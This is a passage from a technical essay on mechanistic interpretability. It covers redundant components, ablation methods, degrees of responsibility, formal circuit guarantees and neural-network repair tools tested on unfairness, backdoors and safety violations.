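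*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion without sorting connections into gates. It proved that the effect measured by ablation equals the effect measured by restoration plus an interaction term, which depends on what the rest of the network is doing. In GPT-2 small, this term is negative for the backup name movers, so ablation understates their importance. Restoration gives a score near zero to heads that matter only when other heads are active.

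The two tests ranked heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) on a grammar task whose prompts differed by one word. The correlation fell to 0.509 on the names task when the second prompt used unrelated names, and to 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 medium. Choosing very similar prompts makes the tests agree, but may hide interactions that matter on other inputs.

### Mueller's argument

Mueller's warning that single ablations miss redundant causes also applies to components that aren't exact duplicates. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and each makes the network more likely to name a country. On questions about the politics of a region, either neuron might be enough to make the network name a country, so ablating only one would have little effect. A researcher who tested only such questions, ablating neurons one at a time, might miss both.

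Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. He replies that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, the omissions would be concentrated in particular kinds of feature.

The second objection is that overdetermination is a problem only for yes-or-no causes, and effects in a network are graded. Mueller replies that ablating one redundant component still has a small effect on a graded scale, and that applying a threshold makes circuit membership yes-or-no anyway. I think the first point matters more. Publishing every component's score would restore the information the threshold discards, but it wouldn't reveal a redundant component if each score came from ablating that component alone.

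He is too optimistic about preemption, however. Simple ablation misses both the main component and the backup if the backup compensates fully, but he writes that it would find the main component and miss only the backup.

### Backup heads after the main heads fail

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small by ablating the name movers first. A year later, McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the "Hydra effect". Gong and colleagues have since generalized the procedure into a method called conditional co-ablation. They ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already ablated, and rank the heads by how much larger the effect is in the second case.

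A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. First ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the original three heads, not to damage in general.

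Gong and colleagues also applied Wang's original standard of completeness by comparing how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. The responses differed by 0.47 logits when the circuit lacked the backups. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced the difference to 0.24, but adding eight random heads didn't help.

Their measurements also show how far the case departs from textbook preemption. The eight documented backups weren't idle in the intact model. Together they already added 0.57 logits to the right name's lead, and after the ablation they added 1.68. Freezing them at their original activations, as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition allows, took a further 0.57 off the lead. That left about 1.7, so on average the model still preferred the right name, and other components must also support that answer. If the outcome is "the right name leads", freezing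 these eight heads isn't enough to make the name movers a cause of it on a typical prompt.

The method needs a known set of main heads to start from. The evidence for it is also weaker beyond this circuit. In four kinds of circuit, Gong and colleagues compared the method's scores with direct measurements of how much each head compensated, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads it chose completed circuits better than adding random heads. But in three of those models, adding the next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well.

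### Evidence of overdetermination since 2024

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a group of neurons that comes close to simultaneous overdetermination, which nobody had demonstrated when Mueller wrote. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly mattered together across ten million prompts. The group has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, and they make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

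Shilov and colleagues measured damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Ablating the six neurons in the otherwise intact model gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually had almost no effect. They then ablated nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers and tried all 64 combinations of the six.

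| Members of the group left active | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the neurons in layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| Only the neuron in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, yet removing only that neuron makes almost no difference. The other five were active all along, as in the overdetermined spam filter. They can't be backups that switch on when the layer 14 neuron fails, because they are in earlier layers and the model has already computed them. Later layers might still compensate for the loss, but only by using the other five, since removing all six does so much damage.

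A smallest faithful circuit could include just the neurons in layers 14 and 5 and omit the other four. We can estimate degrees of responsibility from the table if we treat the averages as a single outcome. If failure begins at a divergence of 1, removing any two neurons isn't enough to cause it, but removing the neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12 is, so each of those three has a degree of 1/3. If failure begins at 0.5, removing the neurons in layers 14 and 5 is enough, and each has a degree of 1/2.

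This evidence is limited because the 64 combinations come from a model that had already lost most of the MLP neurons in six layers, and because Shilov and colleagues used 100 prompts on which the group had passed their tests. Redundancy also varies between groups. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Redundancy also appears in much smaller models. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to sort numbers and studied components with large gradients but small ablation effects. Ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye calls this a 14-fold difference, but the ratio partly reflects the size of the group, since it compares a whole group with a single component. The individual runs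 are more convincing. In one, ablating the components one at a time did no harm on average, but ablating them together reduced accuracy from 73 percent to 0.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating single units in a language model with a specially designed feed-forward layer barely changed the model's predictions, because training had spread each feature over many units. The paper recommends ablating the feature's direction in activation space instead, which removes the feature from all the units at once. This treats the redundant units as one component, which avoids searching for combinations of units, but it requires knowing which feature to look for.

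Models can also differ in whether one neuron or many carry a signal. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five models a record with a website's name and internet address and asked for one of the two. In each model, a detector built from one to nine attention heads recognised such questions with at least 99.5 percent accuracy. They then tried to build the detector from a single neuron, meaning one number in a head's output. In Qwen3.5-4B, one neuron worked almost as well as all the heads, but in Qwen3-8B the best neuron was right only 53.9 percent of the time. On records from another source, the single-neuron detectors did worse than chance in three of the five models, while the whole-head detectors still worked well.

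These detectors show where one can read the signal, but not which neurons the model depends on. Kadir and colleagues say joint ablations are still necessary to tell whether several neurons carry copies of the signal or each carries a part of it. They also searched for the responsible heads in two ways, by ablating heads one at a time and by ablating a growing group. The two lists shared only three to five heads, but ablating the heads on either list did similar damage. This makes any single list of responsible heads look arbitrary, but it isn't evidence of backups, because if the two sets could replace each other, ablating one would have done little harm.

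*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence against compact backups. It describes circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. After removing each circuit, the researchers repeated the search and found almost nothing that could do the task. They note that a backup might be spread over many more connections or need a different search. They searched with a variant of EAP, and according to Chen and colleagues' analysis, that kind of method would miss several small backups that could replace one another.

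### Circuits with guarantees

Most circuits come with no guarantee beyond the inputs and replacement values that the researcher tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that can prove facts about a network for a whole continuous range of values. They guarantee two kinds of faithfulness:

- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the network's for every input in a region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image.
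- **Patching robustness:** the output also stays close when the components outside the circuit take any values that they could take on inputs in the region.

Patching robustness resembles Beckers's requirement that a sufficient set guarantee the outcome whatever values the other variables take. Restricting the other variables to values that the network can produce avoids the problem of extreme activations.

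Hadad and colleagues tested small image classifiers. On handwritten digits, circuits found by sampling were robust to small input changes in 19.2 percent of cases. Certified circuits were robust in every case and slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons compared with 12.6. Each certified circuit took about ten minutes to find, compared with a fraction of a second for sampling. The software can't yet handle large language models.

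They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a network that combines six components by exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Given inputs x₁ and x₂, the components v₁ to v₆ compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. The duplicates cancel, so the whole network computes x₂.

| Kind of minimality | What breaks the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
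| Locally minimal | removing any single component | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any component or group of components | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | as above, and no faithful circuit is smaller | {v₁} |

The second example shows why testing components one at a time isn't enough. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which performs the task by itself.

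A simple one-at-a-time search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds for circuits with both kinds of robustness, under certain conditions on the ranges of values. The property may not hold in ordinary experiments. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the right name's lead by 3.68 logits, but ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit and leaving the other 118 intact lowered it by about 4.7.

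None of these guarantees ensures that a circuit includes redundant components. In the overdetermined spam filter, the circuit {A} is faithful, and it is minimal in the strongest sense because it omits B. Hadad and colleagues also study blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every possible circuit. The filter's only minimal blocking set is {A, B}, which is also the cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. They prove that, if adding components never breaks a circuit, a smallest circuit is a smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set.

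For the moderation network, the minimal circuits are {A} and {B, C}, and the minimal blocking sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. We can work out either list from the other. If nothing needs freezing, a component's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal blocking set that contains it. A complete list of minimal circuits would therefore be enough to calculate these degrees, but researchers usually publish only one circuit.

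### Connections and order

A circuit also records which components feed into which others, and in what order, while a list of scores does not. Mueller illustrates this with a small language model, Pythia-70M, continuing a numbered list. An earlier circuit for the task included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no inputs to that feature. Mueller repeated the search with that feature as the outcome. He found features in the first layer that detect particular numbers, then features that detect lists of numbers, then features that detect increasing sequences. From a score alone, an engineer could tell that the layer 3 feature mattered, but not how the model computed it.

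However, a path of connections doesn't prove that its first component affected the output. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller therefore recommends reading each connection as a claim only about the two components it connects, unless an experiment has tested the whole path.

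Whether a circuit includes redundant components also depends on the method used to find its connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses no interventions. It predicts each component's recorded activations from those of earlier components, using lasso regression, which favours explanations with few predictors. On benchmark circuits, this was about as accurate as methods based on interventions and much faster. The paper describes the result as a map of the strongest dependencies, not a measurement of causal effects. Lasso tends to keep one of several nearly identical predictors and drop the rest, so it may omit duplicates much as ACDC does.

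Even a circuit diagram with every connection doesn't show how a component combines its inputs. The two spam filters have the same diagram, with arrows from A and B to the output, although one is an AND gate and the other an OR gate. Chen and colleagues' gate labels would show this difference. For the network with a main head and a backup, the diagram would need an arrow from the main head to the backup, marked as inhibitory.

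## Does a graded score help find and repair faults?

To debug a network, an engineer has to locate the components that produced a failure, choose a change that removes it, and check that the change works without causing new failures. Circuits, degrees of responsibility and Shapley values all help locate a fault. Choosing a repair is harder, because the engineer needs to know which components to change together, and separate scores don't contain that information.

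### Repairing the moderation network

The moderation network blocks a message if A is on or if B and C are both on, and the harmless question about slugs switches on all three. If the engineer can only ablate units, a repair is a set of units whose ablation lets the message through, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it would also work. The minimal repairs are the blocking sets found earlier, {A, B} and {A, C}.

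| Guide | Units to ablate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient circuit | A | still blocked by B and C |
| Highest Shapley value | A | still blocked by B and C |
| Two highest Shapley values | A and either B or C | message goes through |
| Degrees of responsibility (1/2 each) | any two units | message goes through, unless the two are B and C |
| Causes under the modified definition | A and B, or A and C | message goes through |

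The circuit fails as a guide to repair because it describes only one way of producing the mistake, and a repair has to block all of them. The degrees correctly show that one ablation won't be enough, but they don't rule out ablating B and C together, which doesn't repair the mistake.

The Shapley ranking happens to lead to a working pair here, but it doesn't indicate how many units to ablate. It doesn't help in a network that fails when at least one of A and B is on and at least one of C and D is on. If all four are on, each has a Shapley value of 1/4 and a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but ablating a pair repairs the network for only two of the six pairs, {A, B} and {C, D}.

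### The degree gives the size of a repair

If ablations can only remove a failure and never bring it back, a component's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal repair that contains it. Here k counts only ablated components, and everything else recomputes. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose component X belongs to a minimal repair of size r. If we ablate the other r − 1 members, the failure remains, because otherwise they would be a smaller repair. Ablating X as well removes the failure. X is therefore critical after r − 1 changes, so its degree is at least 1/r.
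2. Suppose X becomes critical after we ablate a set W of k other components. W and X together are a repair, so they contain a minimal one. That minimal repair must include X. Otherwise it would lie inside W, and since further ablations can't bring the failure back, W would already be a repair. X therefore belongs to a minimal repair with at most k + 1 members.

The smallest possible k is therefore one less than the size of the smallest minimal repair containing X. A component in no minimal repair has a degree of 0.

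If no component scores above 1/3, for example, the engineer can stop looking for a repair that ablates only one or two.

The engineer could also find a smallest repair by ablating any component with the highest degree, recalculating the scores and repeating. In the moderation network, ablating B raises A's degree to 1 and lowers C's to 0, so the engineer would ablate A next. But recalculating is unnecessary if the engineer calculated B's degree by searching for contingencies, because that search has already found a witness, which is to ablate A first. The witness gives the repair {A, B} directly, so it is more useful than the degree, and reporting it takes no further computation.

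The result may not hold if some component suppresses the failure. Suppose a network fails if A is on, or if D is on while a safeguard S is off. All three are currently on. Ablating A removes the failure, but ablating S as well lets D cause it. The only minimal repair is {A}, yet D has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 under the original definition, because it becomes critical once we ablate A and S. Language models may well contain such components, since ablating every head in GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating only those in the circuit.

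Engineers who diagnose faulty hardware have studied much the same problem since the 1980s. In consistency-based diagnosis, which Ray Reiter proposed in 1987, a diagnosis is a set of components such that the system's description becomes consistent with its observed behaviour once we stop assuming those components work normally. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) connects this method to the degree of responsibility. A component is an actual cause with a given minimal contingency set exactly when together they form a minimal diagnosis.

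His example is an OR gate that receives a 1 and the output of an AND gate. The OR gate should output 1 but outputs 0. A fault in the OR gate would explain this output. A fault in only the AND gate would not, because a working OR gate would output 1 whatever the AND gate did. The OR gate therefore has a degree of 1 and the AND gate a degree of 0.

Bertossi's result relies on a condition like the one in the proof. His model describes how working components behave but doesn't constrain how faulty ones do, so adding suspects to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis. The analogy with trained networks is limited because a hardware engineer can compare each gate with its specification, whereas every unit in a trained network computes exactly what its weights prescribe, even when the output is wrong.

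A minimal repair can also be a bad one. With either A and B or A and C ablated, the moderation network never blocks any messages, even dangerous ones. Most repair tools therefore change the weights of suspect neurons instead of removing the neurons.

### Locating faulty neurons

The earliest of these methods borrowed its scores from software testing, where a line of code is suspicious if it runs often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, counted how often each hidden neuron was active when an image classifier was right and when it was wrong. One of their three formulas, called Ochiai, is

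suspiciousness = F / √(all failures × (F + P))

where F is the number of failures in which the neuron was active and P is the number of correct answers in which it was active. Suppose a network makes 20 mistakes on 100 images. A neuron active in 16 of the mistakes and 9 of the correct answers scores 0.72. One active in 16 mistakes and 64 correct answers scores only 0.40.

Unlike single ablations, counting can flag both units of the overdetermined spam filter. But it would also flag a neuron that is active in every failure and has no influence on the output. To test their scores, Eniser and colleagues altered correctly classified images to increase the activation of suspicious neurons. On one small network that recognised handwritten digits, accuracy on the altered images fell to between 16 and 26 percent when they targeted the most suspicious neuron, compared with 59 percent for a random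 one. This shows that the chosen neurons can cause mistakes when an image is designed to excite them, but not that they caused the original mistakes. The experiment did not include a repair.

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents CARE, a tool that uses interventions instead of counting. CARE fixes one hidden neuron at a chosen value, runs the network on many inputs, and measures the average bad behaviour. It then adjusts the weights of the top 10 percent of neurons, using a search algorithm that rewards both better behaviour and preserved accuracy.

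Sun and colleagues tested CARE on three kinds of fault. Some networks treated people differently by race, age or gender. Others contained a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a classifier give an attacker's chosen label to any image with a certain pattern. The rest broke safety rules for avoiding aircraft collisions. The table averages the results reported for each network and type of unfairness.

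| Neurons adjusted | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by CARE | 62% | 1.5 points | 99% | 99.8% |
| Chosen by gradients | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% | 36% |
| Random | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% | 24% |
| All | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% | 74% |

Choosing the right neurons made a very large difference for backdoors and safety violations. For fairness, adjusting random neurons removed more of the unfairness than CARE did, but lost about eight times as much accuracy. Adjusting every neuron did poorly partly because the search had many more weights to set within a time limit.

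CARE tests neurons by changing one at a time, so it could miss redundant ones, much as leave-one-out testing missed most of the responsible parts in the FunnelAudit study. CARE may have succeeded anyway because adjusting a tenth of the neurons gives its search enough freedom to override the effects of any redundant neurons it leaves unchanged.

### Shapley-guided repair

A newer tool, SHARPEN, approximates Shapley values with Deep SHAP, which needs only one backward pass through the network instead of thousands of runs (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*). SHARPEN ranks the layers, then picks the highest-scoring neurons or filters within the most suspicious layers. In the main test, adjusting 20 neurons worked best, because adjusting fewer missed important neurons and adjusting more made the search harder.

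Adjusting the top-ranked neurons repaired faults better than adjusting random or low-ranked ones. In an image classifier, it cut a backdoor's success by 99.12 percent, compared with 0.51 percent for random neurons and 0.05 percent for the lowest-ranked. In a model that predicted incomes, the corresponding reductions in racial unfairness were 90.80, 36.36 and 16.67 percent. A different search algorithm also repaired the unfair networks when it adjusted the same top-ranked neurons, so the repair did not depend on one particular algorithm.

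The backdoor experiments made the fault unusually easy to locate because SHARPEN had a clean version of the network from before the attack. It scored each neuron by how much its Shapley value differed between the clean and attacked versions. An engineer who had a clean version could go back to it instead of repairing the attacked one. The experiments are good evidence that location matters. But they didn't compare Shapley values with a simpler measure, such as the difference in activation between the two networks, so they are weak evidence that finding the location requires Shapley values.

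Like Ghorbani and Zou's repairs, these experiments dealt with patterns of failure across many inputs, not with the cause of one particular output.

### Repairing ordinary mistakes

Repair is much less successful when the fault is an ordinary wrong answer. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods, including CARE, on five image datasets. Methods that changed selected neurons corrected an average of 7.32 percent of the wrong answers, while methods that changed the whole model, mostly by retraining or fine-tuning it, corrected 14.82 percent.

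Repairs corrected more than 5 percent of the wrong answers without lowering overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset. Ten of those 11 repairs changed the whole model. On the largest network, a 249-layer classifier with a thousand categories, the neuron-level method Arachne corrected only about 0.3 percent of the wrong answers.

These results probably differ from those for backdoors largely because the faults are different. An attacker plants a backdoor, and a small group of neurons may be enough to carry it. Ordinary mistakes can have many unrelated causes, such as missing training data, and may not come from any small group of neurons. You et al. left out methods designed only for backdoors or unfairness, so their averages don't contradict the earlier successes.

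You and colleagues also found problems with how repairs had been checked. Some researchers had used part of the test set to make the repair, or had picked the best repaired model by its test results. Either practice can make a method look better than it is. In their own study, You and colleagues used separate images for repairing the model, selecting the best repair and testing it.

Repairs often introduced new mistakes. After a neuron-level repair, the model's answers changed from right to wrong on an average of 1.72 percent of all test images, compared with 1.94 percent after a whole-model repair. Changing only selected neurons therefore did little to prevent new mistakes. One retraining method corrected 36.49 percent of the wrong answers but caused new mistakes on 12.39 percent of the images.

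A causal score can't replace this kind of test, but it can help find inputs worth testing. In *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) calculated each neuron's Shapley value for the change in a network's loss (its training error) when they added slight noise to an input. They then searched for inputs that activated as many high-scoring neurons as possible. The search found about five times as many errors caused by polluted training data as earlier methods of generating tests, and about 1.2 times as many caused by adversarial inputs.

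### Explaining a car crash

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of responsibility as a debugging aid. It studied 32 crashes of a simulated car, which a neural network steered along a track with obstacles using a laser scan of the area ahead. The study assigned responsibility to the obstacles and treated the network as a black box, so it provides no direct evidence about neurons.

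They wanted the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce each crash with all the others removed. This is the counterpart of a smallest sufficient circuit. Their method works as follows:

1. Remove random sets of obstacles and rerun the simulation.
2. Record each removed set that prevents the original crash, and discard any that contains a smaller recorded set.
3. Score each obstacle as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it.
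4. Clear the track and add obstacles in order of their scores until the original crash happens again.
5. Search within the added obstacles for the smallest set that reproduces the crash.

The third step estimates the degree of responsibility by the rule used in the proof above, but from a random sample of removals. The table gives the median number of simulations per crash.

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Guided search, 100 random removals | Guided search, 200 random removals |
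|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 |

Computing the scores from 200 random removals saved a lot of work on the two more crowded tracks, but took more work than it saved on the others. With 15 obstacles and only 100 removals, the scores were so unreliable that the guided search took longer than trying everything.

Without the last step, the median explanation for a track with 15 obstacles contained 7.5 obstacles instead of 3, even with 200 removals. The scores helped decide where to search first, but the ranking alone was a poor explanation. Elimelech and colleagues compared their method only with exhaustive search, so it is unclear how well a random order would have done with the same final step. They left finding the smallest removals that prevent a crash, which correspond to minimal repairs, to future work.

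Their definition of the outcome also matters for networks. In one example, removing an obstacle prevented the original crash, but the car then hit a different obstacle. They counted this as a different failure, because otherwise the removed obstacle would have seemed irrelevant to the first crash. Similarly, ablating a component may make a language model replace one wrong answer with another. The component is then a cause of the original answer, but ablating it has not repaired the model, which is still wrong.

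### The cause may not be the best place for a repair

Researchers often support a claim that a language model stores a fact in a particular component by editing that component and checking that the model's answers change as expected. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, object that this test doesn't show whether stronger localisation makes an edit more successful, whether that component has to be edited, or whether another would be a better choice. They found that where a causal analysis locates a fact doesn't predict where editing works best.

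In the moderation network, for example, an engineer could add a unit that recognises garden pests and give it a strong negative connection to the output, instead of ablating A and B. The question about slugs would then go through, and the network would still block other messages that look dangerous. The new unit had no part in the mistake, so no measure of causation could have identified it. The proof about minimal repairs doesn't apply here because it covers only repairs that remove components.

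The finding seems to conflict with the results for backdoors, where adjusting random neurons achieved almost nothing. The size of the change may explain this. An edit to a language model can rewrite the weights of a whole layer, which may be enough to override a fact stored elsewhere, whereas a repair limited to 20 neurons can change much less. CARE's fairness results suggest another explanation, that knowing the cause may sometimes matter less for making a repair work than for limiting its side effects. Adjusting random neurons removed unfairness well enough, but it reduced accuracy far more than adjusting the neurons CARE selected.

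### The case for circuits

None of these studies calculated degrees of responsibility for a language model's hidden components or compared how well such scores and circuits guide repair. The argument for circuits therefore depends on their more general advantages.

A circuit gives one explanation for many inputs. This suits faults like backdoors, which affect every input that contains the trigger. With degrees of responsibility, an engineer with 1,000 bad outputs would have to run 1,000 searches and then look for a pattern in the witnesses. The advantage of circuits is greater for heads and MLP blocks than for neurons, because a task's neuron circuit omits most of the neurons that rank highest on any one input.

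A circuit also shows how components are connected, so an engineer can consider cutting a connection instead of ablating a whole component. Suppose unit A in the moderation network also helped decide which messages a person should review. Cutting only its connection to the blocking output would leave the review system intact, but a score for A as a whole wouldn't show this option.

Gradient-based methods such as edge attribution patching also find a circuit with far less computation than a search for responsible heads, which would need half a million runs per input in GPT-2 small.

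The main weakness of circuits is that searches based on ablation tend to omit alternative routes, as the analysis of OR gates showed. An engineer repairing a failure can partly make up for this by finding a circuit that produces the failure, ablating one of its components, and searching what remains for another such circuit, repeating these steps until the failure disappears. This procedure resembles an established way of computing diagnoses, which Bertossi describes as choosing at least one component from every set of components that can't all be working normally.

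In the moderation network, the first circuit is {A}. With A ablated, the next is {B, C}, and ablating either member completes a repair. Trying every choice at each step would find all the minimal repairs if ablations never bring the failure back and each search finds a circuit whenever one exists. The number of choices can grow exponentially, so in a large network the engineer would probably have to stop at the first repair that passes the tests.
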